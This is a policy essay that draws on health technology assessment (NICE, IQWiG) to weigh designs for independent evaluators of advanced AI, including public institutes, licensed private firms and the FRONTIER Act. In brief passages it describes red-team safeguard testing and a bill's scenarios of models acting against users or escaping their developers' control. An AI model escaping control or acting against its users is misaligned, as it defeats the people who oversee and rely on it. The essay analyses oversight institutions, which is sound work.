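# Designing independent AI evaluation bodies: lessons from health technology assessment

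## How health agencies judge new treatments, and who evaluates advanced AI

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic review of a treatment's benefits, harms and costs to inform a decision on whether to pay for it. The "technology" may be a drug, a device or a diagnostic test. Many countries have an HTA agency that carries out or organises these reviews, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in England and the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) in Germany. Its job differs from that of a drug regulator, which decides whether a manufacturer may sell a drug at all, based on evidence that it works and is acceptably safe. The HTA agency assesses whether the drug is worth its price to a health service that could spend the same money on other patients.

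Manufacturers, patients and ministers all have reasons to want a health agency to recommend a new treatment, and the manufacturer usually ran the trials the agency relies on. Bodies that evaluate advanced AI models are in a similar position. A handful of very large companies hold most of the evidence, have a large stake in the result, and employ many of the people qualified to judge it. Government institutes for testing AI date only from 2023, while NICE opened in 1999, so it and its counterparts abroad have a much longer record of how such pressure affects evaluators.

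### The QALY and the threshold

To compare a lung drug with a hip operation, an agency needs a common unit of benefit. NICE, like many HTA agencies, uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. According to its appraisal manual (NICE, 2022), analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying the time a patient spends in each state of health by that state's utility and adding up the results. Utility is a score on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Patients report their own health on a standard questionnaire, and a representative sample of the public supplies the utilities by choosing between states of health.

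Take an imaginary drug for a progressive lung disease. On the existing treatment, patients live two more years at a utility of 0.6, which makes 1.2 QALYs. On the new drug they live two and a half years at 0.72, which makes 1.8. The drug therefore adds 0.6 QALY. Suppose it also costs the National Health Service (NHS) £19,800 more per patient, after subtracting the hospital stays it prevents. Then:

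£19,800 ÷ 0.6 QALY = £33,000 per QALY

(A real appraisal would also discount costs and benefits that fall in later years.)

The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most an agency will normally pay for one extra QALY. NICE uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until ministers raised it in 2026 (NICE, 2026). The NHS has a fixed budget, so money spent on a new drug comes out of other patients' care, and the threshold is an estimate of the health those patients lose. NICE has no exact cut-off because nobody knows exactly how large that loss is. At £25,000 per QALY, the £19,800 would have bought 0.79 QALY elsewhere, so the NHS ends up 0.19 QALY worse off for each lung patient it treats. At £35,000 per QALY, the same money would have bought 0.57 QALY, so the NHS ends up very slightly better off. NICE asks for the calculation at both values.

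The committee can recommend or reject a drug that costs £33,000 per QALY gained. If it rejects one below £25,000, it has to explain its doubts about the model or the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it has to address how certain the estimate is, what benefits the QALY leaves out, and whether the drug affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for recommending the drug on those grounds has to be stronger the higher the figure.

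NICE can also give QALYs extra weight when a disease is severe. It compares the QALYs patients can expect on existing treatment with what the general population of the same age and sex can expect. If the general population figure for the lung patients is nine, they lose 7.8 QALYs, or 87%, and NICE applies a weight of 1.2 to losses between 85% and 95%. The drug's 0.6 QALY then counts as 0.72, and its cost falls to £27,500 per QALY. If the patients were older and the general population figure were only six, the loss would be 80% and the drug would get no extra weight.

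### One drug through NICE

NICE publishes several kinds of guidance, but the NHS's legal duty to fund treatments covers only those recommended through technology appraisals and a parallel programme for very rare diseases. NICE's *How we develop technology appraisal guidance* lists eleven steps, and the early ones come before NICE receives any evidence. The Department of Health and Social Care refers the drug to NICE, which writes a scope defining the patients and the comparator, the treatment in current use that the new drug might replace. Manufacturers read drafts of the scope closely because the rest of the appraisal measures the drug against the comparator, and a drug that looks much better than an old treatment may be only slightly better than a newer one.

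NICE's *Developing the guidance* then gives the manufacturer 56 days to submit its evidence, which includes a systematic review of the trials and an economic model. The model is a computer program, often a spreadsheet, that follows imaginary patients through the stages of the disease with and without the drug and adds up their health and their costs. Trials usually end long before the patients die, so the model has to project what happens afterward. NICE wants several projections, including one in which the drug has no further benefit once patients stop taking it. The manufacturer must hand over the model's full code, and its medical director must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the relevant trial data. The company must also let drug regulators share their copies of the data with NICE if it fails to provide the data itself.

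The submission lets the manufacturer set the starting figures. In its main analysis, the manufacturer chooses how long to assume the benefit lasts and how much value to give a month of better breathing, and everyone else begins by responding to those choices. If the submission contains too little evidence, NICE can end the appraisal and tell the NHS that it is unable to make a recommendation.

NICE passes the submission to an external assessment group, an outside team, usually academic, that checks a manufacturer's evidence. Seven university centres do this work, including those at York, Sheffield and Exeter. The group and NICE's own analyst have 21 days to ask questions and request further analyses, and the manufacturer has 14 days to reply. The group consults its own clinicians, may change the model and rerun it, and writes a report, which the manufacturer can check for factual errors.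 Suppose the group finds no good evidence that the lung drug keeps working after the trial ended, and cuts the gain from 0.6 QALY to 0.45. The cost per QALY then rises from £33,000 to £44,000.

Manufacturers have reason to take this critique seriously. Their trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), keeps a database of appraisals. In ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), the committee's final cost per QALY was closer to the assessment group's figure than to the manufacturer's in 70% of topics in 2024–25, up from 55% the year before. ABPI has its own motives for publishing these percentages, and they don't show which side had the better estimate, but they do suggest that the outside check changes results.

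The university team analyses the evidence (assessment), and a standing committee uses that analysis to decide what to recommend (appraisal). NICE recruits committee members by open advertisement from the NHS, universities, regulation, life sciences companies and the lay public, for an initial term of three years. Members declare their interests at the start of each meeting. In the public session they question the university team and hear from clinicians and patients, and two people from the manufacturer may answer questions and correct factual errors. The committee then meets in private to discuss confidential material such as discounts. NICE asks the manufacturer and the university team to leave before the members agree a recommendation. NICE staff stay but take no part in the decision.

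If the committee says no, the manufacturer can usually negotiate. NICE tells the manufacturer which assumptions the committee preferred, and the manufacturer has seven days to say whether it accepts them and will offer a bigger discount. It gets one such opportunity at this stage. With a gain of 0.45 QALY, the lung drug reaches £35,000 per QALY only if its extra cost per patient falls from £19,800 to £15,750. Had the committee accepted a gain of 0.6 QALY, the manufacturer could have charged up to £21,000 extra at the same cost per QALY, so the disputed 0.15 QALY is worth £5,250 per patient.

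NICE normally consults on draft guidance only when the committee has refused the drug, or has restricted it more than the manufacturer and the experts wanted. Registered organisations have 28 days to comment, and members of the public can also respond. The draft normally gives the committee's preferred assumptions and, where appropriate, the highest cost per QALY it would accept, so the manufacturer knows what price to aim for. Patient groups can point to benefits that the trial did not measure. Respondents can submit new evidence only if NICE agrees. The committee meets again, usually about two months after its first meeting, and agrees a final draft, which the manufacturer and other consultees may appeal against.

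The committee can recommend the drug for everyone its licence covers or for a narrower group. It can also allow the drug's use for up to five years while the manufacturer collects more data, restrict it to research, or refuse it. If the committee recommends the drug, the NHS "is legally obliged to fund and resource" it, according to NICE's *About technology appraisal guidance*. Local NHS budget-holders must start paying within 90 days, or 30 for a cancer medicine, according to NICE's *Implementation flowcharts*, and they must leave the choice to use the drug to the doctor and the patient. One decision therefore opens a national market, so the manufacturer does not have to persuade each local budget-holder.

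In a set of questions and answers on the new threshold, NICE said it recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year. That rate alone doesn't show whether NICE is lenient or gets better terms before approving a treatment. Manufacturers have several chances to cut their prices before the committee's final decision, and some approvals may cover fewer patients than the manufacturer asked for.

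### Capture

That ambiguity affects every argument about whether companies have too much influence over the bodies that judge them. A public-interest body is captured when its judgments steadily shift in favour of those it judges or another organised interest, with or without corruption. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that shuts out competitors is worth a lot to a few firms and costs each member of the public very little, so the firms organise and the public mostly does not. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers, who wanted heavy trucks, had more trucks, and where the railways had less to fear from competition on short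 routes.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss dispute the impression Stigler's account can give, that any such body will naturally be captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited, they argue that scholars diagnose capture far too readily, often only because an industry liked a decision. They think a diagnosis requires an account of what the public interest required, proof of a shift away from it and towards the industry, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulator still does some good. By their standard, NICE's 91% does not by itself show capture. A critic would need to show that committees accept weaker evidence or higher prices than their own rules justify, and that they do so because of pressure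 from manufacturers.

Companies can influence evaluators in several ways, which call for different defences. The most obvious is money. An evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it. NICE charges manufacturers for appraisals, but they cannot choose their assessment group. Career interests can also influence an evaluator's staff, though more slowly. Staff who hope to work in the industry in five years may not want a reputation for being difficult, and those who have just left it may still have friends and shares there.

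Even an honest reviewer can reach the manufacturer's conclusion if the manufacturer designed the trial, holds the data and built the model, because the reviewer has no other information to work from. To guard against this dependence, NICE requires the programming code and a signed statement on trial data.

A shared outlook is harder to see and prove. The legal scholar James Kwak called it cultural capture in the Carpenter and Moss volume. Regulators come to identify with the people they deal with every day, or look up to them, and so adopt their idea of what is reasonable. Expertise makes this worse, since the specialists on both sides may have trained in the same departments.

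A company or patient group that cannot persuade the committee can try to bypass it by lobbying the minister who controls the agency's budget and remit. Since 2026, English law has also let ministers set the threshold, a power the government confirmed in DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026).

Closing one of these routes can widen another. A publicly funded evaluator does not depend on companies' fees, but it is more exposed to pressure from ministers. Banning anyone with industry ties protects against conflicts of interest, but it can leave the evaluator with nobody who understands the evidence.

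### Who evaluates advanced AI

A developer is a company that builds advanced AI models, and an AI evaluator is any outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims and practices. AI evaluators are mainly concerned with harm, such as whether a model could act against its users' intentions or help someone mount a cyberattack. Their work is separate from the appraisal of AI products for use in hospitals, which Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) examined for NICE in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*.

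Some evaluations are capability tests, which measure what a model can do when someone wants it to. The evaluator sets tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, gives the model tools and repeated attempts, and compares its score with those of human experts or earlier models. A low score is less informative than a high one, because the testers may have set the model up badly.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of what gets through. Testers act as determined misusers and record whether they can still get the forbidden help and how much effort it takes.

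An audit of company practice covers a developer's people and procedures. An auditor might check who can access the files that contain a trained model, or whether the developer followed its own safety policy before a release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that testing models is not enough without such audits, since even a model that the developer uses only internally can cause harm. They want auditors to examine models, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff.

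Current practice falls well short of that. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Their paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best anyone had managed by January 2026, evaluators still take much of what the developer tells them on trust. At the highest, evaluators could rule out serious deception by the company, but the two upper levels were not yet feasible. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that might carry out or sell such audits, so they have an interest in the proposed remedy, though their description of the problem does not depend on that remedy.

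AI evaluation lacks much of the process that the lung drug went through at NICE. Evaluators have no agreed unit of harm and nothing like a price per QALY. No standing committee weighs the developer's case against an outside critique in public. Unlike a NICE recommendation, which obliges the NHS to pay, an AI evaluator's finding does not normally oblige anyone to act.

Three kinds of organisation evaluate advanced AI. Governments run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. METR, a research group in California and one of the best-known non-profits, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Commercial firms, such as the security company Irregular, test models for developers under contract. Several US bills would have government license private evaluators as "independent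 verification organizations".

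## The case for a public evaluation body

One option is for a public body to evaluate AI, under a statute that sets its duties, powers and source of funding. Supporters start from the fact that developers hold the models, test results and training records. An evaluator that can see this evidence only with the developer's permission has to stay on good terms with the company it is judging. A legal right to documents and access makes the evaluator much less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

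NICE manages without much legal power to demand evidence. If a manufacturer submits too little, NICE won't recommend the drug, and the manufacturer then has little hope of selling it across the NHS. An AI developer can usually release a model whatever an evaluator concludes, so it loses little by refusing to cooperate. An AI evaluator therefore needs legal power more than NICE does.

A public body also has no customers to please. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare the kinds of auditor a government might rely on and count public bodies among the most independent, because no company chooses them and they work under public scrutiny. But Stein and colleagues also describe public bodies' resources as inflexible, and expect them to build up expertise only when the public is worried about the risk.

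The UK government made the argument from public duty in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published when it launched its own evaluator. It argued that developers' safety research follows no common standard, so people need evaluations from someone accountable to the public. It added that only governments can run some national-security tests. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, for example, testers need to know what a working weapon requires, and governments keep that knowledge secret. The government also doubted that it could regulate the technology well without understanding it better.

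Finally, a body that tests every leading developer's models can learn things that no single developer knows. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, the life sciences and several kinds of cybersecurity, officials with continued access to companies' information learned enough to write standard guidelines, and that private auditors could later take over some of the work. Private organisations don't always share what they learn. As examples, Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the financial auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal.

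### What other industries do

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all in the United States, to find out when governments do the checking themselves. The regimes covered fields such as aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The researchers divided each audit into three steps (developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it) and recorded who carried out each one.

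Public bodies did more of the work in industries that Stein and colleagues called "critical", meaning that accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, companies' claims were expensive to check, and the audit involved sensitive information. In aviation, officials take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and officials check only the auditors. Public bodies also did more in industries with a few large firms, perhaps because a slow-moving agency can keep up with a small number of audits.

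Stein and colleagues used this pattern to divide AI evaluation between public bodies and private auditors. In their proposal, public bodies, or experts they appoint, would run the tests that involve a model's inner workings, special access or dangerous information. Private auditors, supervised by a public body, could check a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

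Whether AI belongs with aviation depends on how dangerous it is, which the paper doesn't settle. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors including its risks, its market and the skills an audit needs. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and company accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could average anywhere from 1.7, slightly below power-grid cybersecurity, to 2.86, above every other industry in the study. Events since 2024 suggest the higher end. For instance, Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because of cybersecurity risks (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

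The paper's staffing estimate is rougher still. Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for auditing alone, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They took the number of officials who audit other industries and scaled it to an American AI industry worth $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They acknowledge that the need for audits may not grow in line with revenue.

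The study describes how governments have divided the work, but it does not measure whether any of these regimes is effective. It assumes that the regimes that survive are reasonably well matched to their industries. Aviation is a reason to be careful with that assumption, because it shows that a public body can be responsible for an audit without its officials looking at the evidence themselves. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US regulator had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees.

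### Germany: one body assesses, another decides

Most governments that set up an evaluator put it inside a ministry or just outside one. Germany went further by separating the people who analyse the evidence from both ministers and the people who decide how to act on it.

IQWiG does the analysis. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) founded it in 2004 under Section 139a of Social Code Book V, Germany's statute on public health insurance, which provides for a scientifically independent institute. IQWiG is a foundation under private law, so it is a separate legal entity and not part of a ministry. Half of its money comes from a surcharge on every hospital case, and half from a supplement on payments for outpatient medical and dental care. Manufacturers pay it no fees, and parliament does not vote on its budget each year. The health minister can ask IQWiG directly for a study, but IQWiG may refuse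 unless the ministry pays for it.

The G-BA makes the decisions. It has thirteen voting members: five from the public health insurers, five from the hospitals, doctors and dentists, and three impartial members, including the chair. Patient representatives can speak and propose motions but cannot vote. The health ministry can object if a decision breaks the law, but it may not overrule the G-BA over a disagreement about the evidence.

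When a manufacturer launches a new drug, it sends the G-BA a dossier comparing the drug with existing treatment. The G-BA normally passes the dossier to IQWiG, which has three months to publish a report on how much benefit the drug adds and how certain that is. The manufacturer, doctors and others then comment in writing and at a hearing, and the G-BA decides within another three months. Its rating of the added benefit becomes the starting point for price negotiations between the insurers and the manufacturer. If the manufacturer sends no dossier, or an incomplete one, the law treats the added benefit as unproven, so withholding evidence is penalized automatically, without IQWiG having to accuse the manufacturer.

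Dividing the work this way makes it easier for IQWiG to report unfavorable findings, because its report does not by itself cost the manufacturer any money. The G-BA can reach a different rating, and has gone both higher and lower than IQWiG, but anyone can compare the two documents and ask why they differ. If one body did both jobs in private, nobody outside would know whether it had softened the analysis to suit the decision.

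IQWiG's funding and individual reports are well protected, but the choice of who runs it is less so. The insurers, who save money when a drug rates badly, hold five of the G-BA's votes and sit on the board of IQWiG's foundation. The ministry also has a seat on that board and by law must agree to the choice of director. In 2010 the board declined to renew the first director's contract.

The automatic penalty is probably the easiest part to copy for AI. A law could treat a developer that withholds evidence as having failed to show that its model is safe, and attach a consequence to that failure. Separating assessment from decision is harder, because it requires a decision-maker who must receive the assessment and respond to it in public. Two of the three main public AI evaluators have no such decision-maker.

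### The public AI evaluators in late 2026

Those three are the UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, and the European Commission's AI Office. They differ widely in size. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, a third of it borrowed from another federal fund. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. It had grown to over 100 technical staff, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its former parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In October 2026 the Chancellor promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Commission counted more than 125 people at the AI Office in 2025, but many of them work on policy,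 research funding or the uptake of AI rather than testing models. The AI Office has no budget fixed by statute, and the Commission funds it from the EU's general budget.

They differ even more in law:

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI (United States) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | The EU's AI Act and a Commission decision |
| Reports to | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | The Commission's digital department |
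| Basis for testing | Developers' consent | Developers' consent | Law, since August 2026 |
| Power over a model's release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer |

The UK institute has achieved a lot with developers' consent. DSIT reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But its access still depends on companies agreeing. When the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international limits on AI on 30 November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's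 Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

On the same day, at Burnham's request, the institute published a letter briefing him on the risks. In it, the institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Supporters of a public body hope for roughly this kind of warning, in which technical staff tell the head of government, and then the public, something developers might prefer to put more gently. In this case, though, the institute published its warning because the prime minister wanted it to.

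The institute now works very near the prime minister. In July 2026 Burnham's new government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The Cabinet Office also houses an AI Taskforce whose job includes using AI to boost growth. In September the government named Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute, as both its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Overlaps like this help the institute to be heard in government, but they also put its findings close to people who want the technology to succeed. Germany's design would keep the findings separate from those people.

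CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway notes that these agreements are voluntary and that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She concludes that its tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry. Transformer found another weakness, that neither the federal government nor the developers have to listen to CAISI. When the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier. Its results apparently had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and presidential advisers fought over among themselves. In the German system, the G-BA would have had a published assessment to consider, and anyone could have seen where the G-BA disagreed with it.

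Other agencies have since taken over part of the work. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. In a letter describing these arrangements, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, after reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop. According to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), the administration had settled the details of the tests by August, and they remained voluntary. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not released the framework.

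The strongest argument for a public evaluation body is that it can have legal power, but a statute would not necessarily give CAISI any more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, would write the centre into law but deny it any regulatory or enforcement authority. Developers would still choose whether to take part, and the centre would need their consent to publish information they had shared. No government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned.

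The AI Office does have that power. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer of general-purpose models. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little record of how firmly the Commission will use them against a large American company. The AI Office, which also promotes the use of AI in Europe, is a department of the Commission, so the same institution can investigate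 a developer, judge the evidence and impose the fine.

### Slow, badly paid and close to ministers

The usual objection is that government is poorly suited to this work. Developers release new models every few months and can pay far more than the civil service. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their shares leave the US government unable to compete with industry.

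Supporters can point to the UK institute, which recruited more than 100 technical staff within about three years. That suggests the problem is partly money and hiring rules, which governments can change. The House bill would let CAISI pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, but Stein and colleagues had hundreds in mind. The bill would also authorise $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to put CAISI into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

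Another complaint about public testing is that it has not prevented obvious harm. In the House of Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the UK institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). An institute with no say over releases could hardly have stopped this, so the example is at least as much a reason to give a public evaluator more power as a reason not to have one.

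The objection that a public body is exposed to ministers is harder to answer. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In Britain, a single change of government moved the institute to a new department. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported a warning from Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, that such reorganisations take twelve months, or about three generations of leading AI models. That looks too pessimistic so far, because by October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

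The reply is to establish the evaluator in law, with a budget and leadership that ministers cannot easily change. Transformer argues that a statute would at least help to insulate CAISI from political influence. IQWiG's levy shows how a legislature can keep an evaluator's funding out of the yearly budget round, though its first director still lost his post. Distance from government can also reduce an evaluator's influence, and Transformer links the UK institute's greater influence to its close ties with the rest of government. Legal protection may also be temporary, since under the House bill CAISI's legal footing would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it.

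## The case for licensed private evaluators

Government has difficulty hiring AI specialists, so one option is for it to license private firms to do the testing. Supporters hope these firms could pay competitive salaries and change their methods quickly, while the licence kept them answerable to the public.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) presents the most developed version of the idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy the services the paper recommends, though he and Hadfield first proposed the scheme in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

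### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark think existing AI regulation has two faults. They call one a technical deficit, meaning that governments tell developers to make their systems fair, robust or safe without telling them what to measure. Canada's toy safety rules, by contrast, include a flammability test that any laboratory can run. A doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written an equivalent test for whether an AI system is fair, and statisticians have several definitions of fairness that no system can satisfy all at once.

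Governments mostly hope that standards bodies will fill in the details. Hadfield and Clark argue that this creates a democratic deficit, because industry engineers write most of the standards and the public cannot vote them out. This did little harm with standards for screw threads or steam boilers, because everyone agreed on the goals, such as preventing boiler explosions. But how much discrimination or danger to accept from an AI system is a political question. The standards are also hard for the public to access. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

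Government's technical deficit may be less permanent than Hadfield and Clark suggest. They report that a Chinese standards body working under government authority quickly turned a 2023 regulation into numerical tests. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Nobody yet knows how such rules affect the quality and cost of the systems.

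In the scheme that Hadfield and Clark call a regulatory market, government decides what result it wants, and private firms work out how to achieve and check it. The result can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. A firm gets a licence by showing that its methods deliver the result. Every developer must hire a licensed firm but can choose which one and switch later. These firms would have more power than ordinary testers or auditors, because they could set technical requirements for the developers that hire them and, with the government's authority, collect fines.

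The market is mainly meant to attract money and talent. Investors put billions into making AI more capable and very little into tools for controlling it. Hadfield and Clark argue that if the law made developers buy evaluations, investors would have a reason to fund better ones, and engineers could leave developers to start evaluation firms. Hadfield and Clark don't think the public sector is good at inventing such tools. They also expect the firms to work across borders. For example, one firm could hold licences in Canada and Japan, and a developer that hired it could sell in both countries, even if the two governments wanted different results.

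Their worked example concerns biological weapons. The government sets a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed testing firm, and appoints a group of experts to grant the licences. A firm must show that its tests justify "high confidence" that a model won't help non-state groups produce certain dangerous toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, inspect the firms often at first, and replace the general principle with more exact requirements as they learn.

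At first, the outcome that government sets would be hardly more precise than the laws Hadfield and Clark criticise. In health, ministers set NICE's threshold, so the university teams do not have to decide what a year of healthy life is worth. A private AI evaluator with only "high confidence" to go on would make some of the political judgments that Hadfield and Clark want to take away from standards committees.

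### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress follows much of this design. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also wants to put CAISI into law, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives with two more members from each party. The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Trahan's office in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

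The bill covers only catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model helps someone make or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The bill sorts developers into tiers by size, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

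| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
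| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power or money, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

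The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has kept to its own safety framework, the document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor does not need a licence but must have experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models. It gets access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer can make it read documents on site and forbid it to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The drafting is unclear about what the government sees, because one clause gives the Under Secretary the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

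A developer could pass that audit by following a weak framework. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's overall practices are good enough. That includes assessing the risks from models the developer uses only internally, which ordinary testing before release would miss.

To be good enough, a developer's precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test resembles a NICE appraisal, but without the QALY or the threshold. The bill does not explain how an IVO should compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic. Each firm that applies for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary, advised by expert panels, decides whether they are adequate. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments. Unless those are detailed, the IVOs will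 make the main judgments, rather than government as Hadfield and Clark intended.

### Licences and conflicts of interest

The bill gives little detail on what makes an IVO independent. Section 3(c) gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders, to ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An applicant must demonstrate this independence to get a licence, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a later change compromises that independence.

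Congress would leave the meaning of "adequate" to the Under Secretary. Section 3(c) doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer, bar the IVO from selling that developer other services, or require staff to wait before moving between the two. The Under Secretary could add all of these protections or none. A strict reading of the requirement might even exclude any firm that depends on developers' fees, as most IVOs presumably would.

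The bill has firmer conflict-of-interest rules for the yearly audit than for the IVOs, even though the audit matters less. A developer and its auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on its findings. Section 5, which governs the IVOs, contains neither rule. It does require the IVO's lead partner to certify in each report that the firm has no conflicts of interest, but the Under Secretary's rules would define what counts as one.

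A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room to take on the work. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, whether from high standards or reluctance, the requirement would not take effect. To make assessments easier to staff, the bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of the work to specialists, who must follow the same rules, but the IVO remains responsible for the result.

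### What an IVO does with its findings

An IVO would have far more access than most AI evaluators have now. The developer must promptly give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and can impose only the security rules needed to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The IVO must describe any important restriction in its report, so readers can at least learn when a developer has withheld evidence.

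The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to bargain over the findings before the government sees them. NICE, by contrast, lets the manufacturer check the university team's report for factual errors. The bill's approach better protects the evaluator from pressure, but a simple mistake could reach the government uncorrected.

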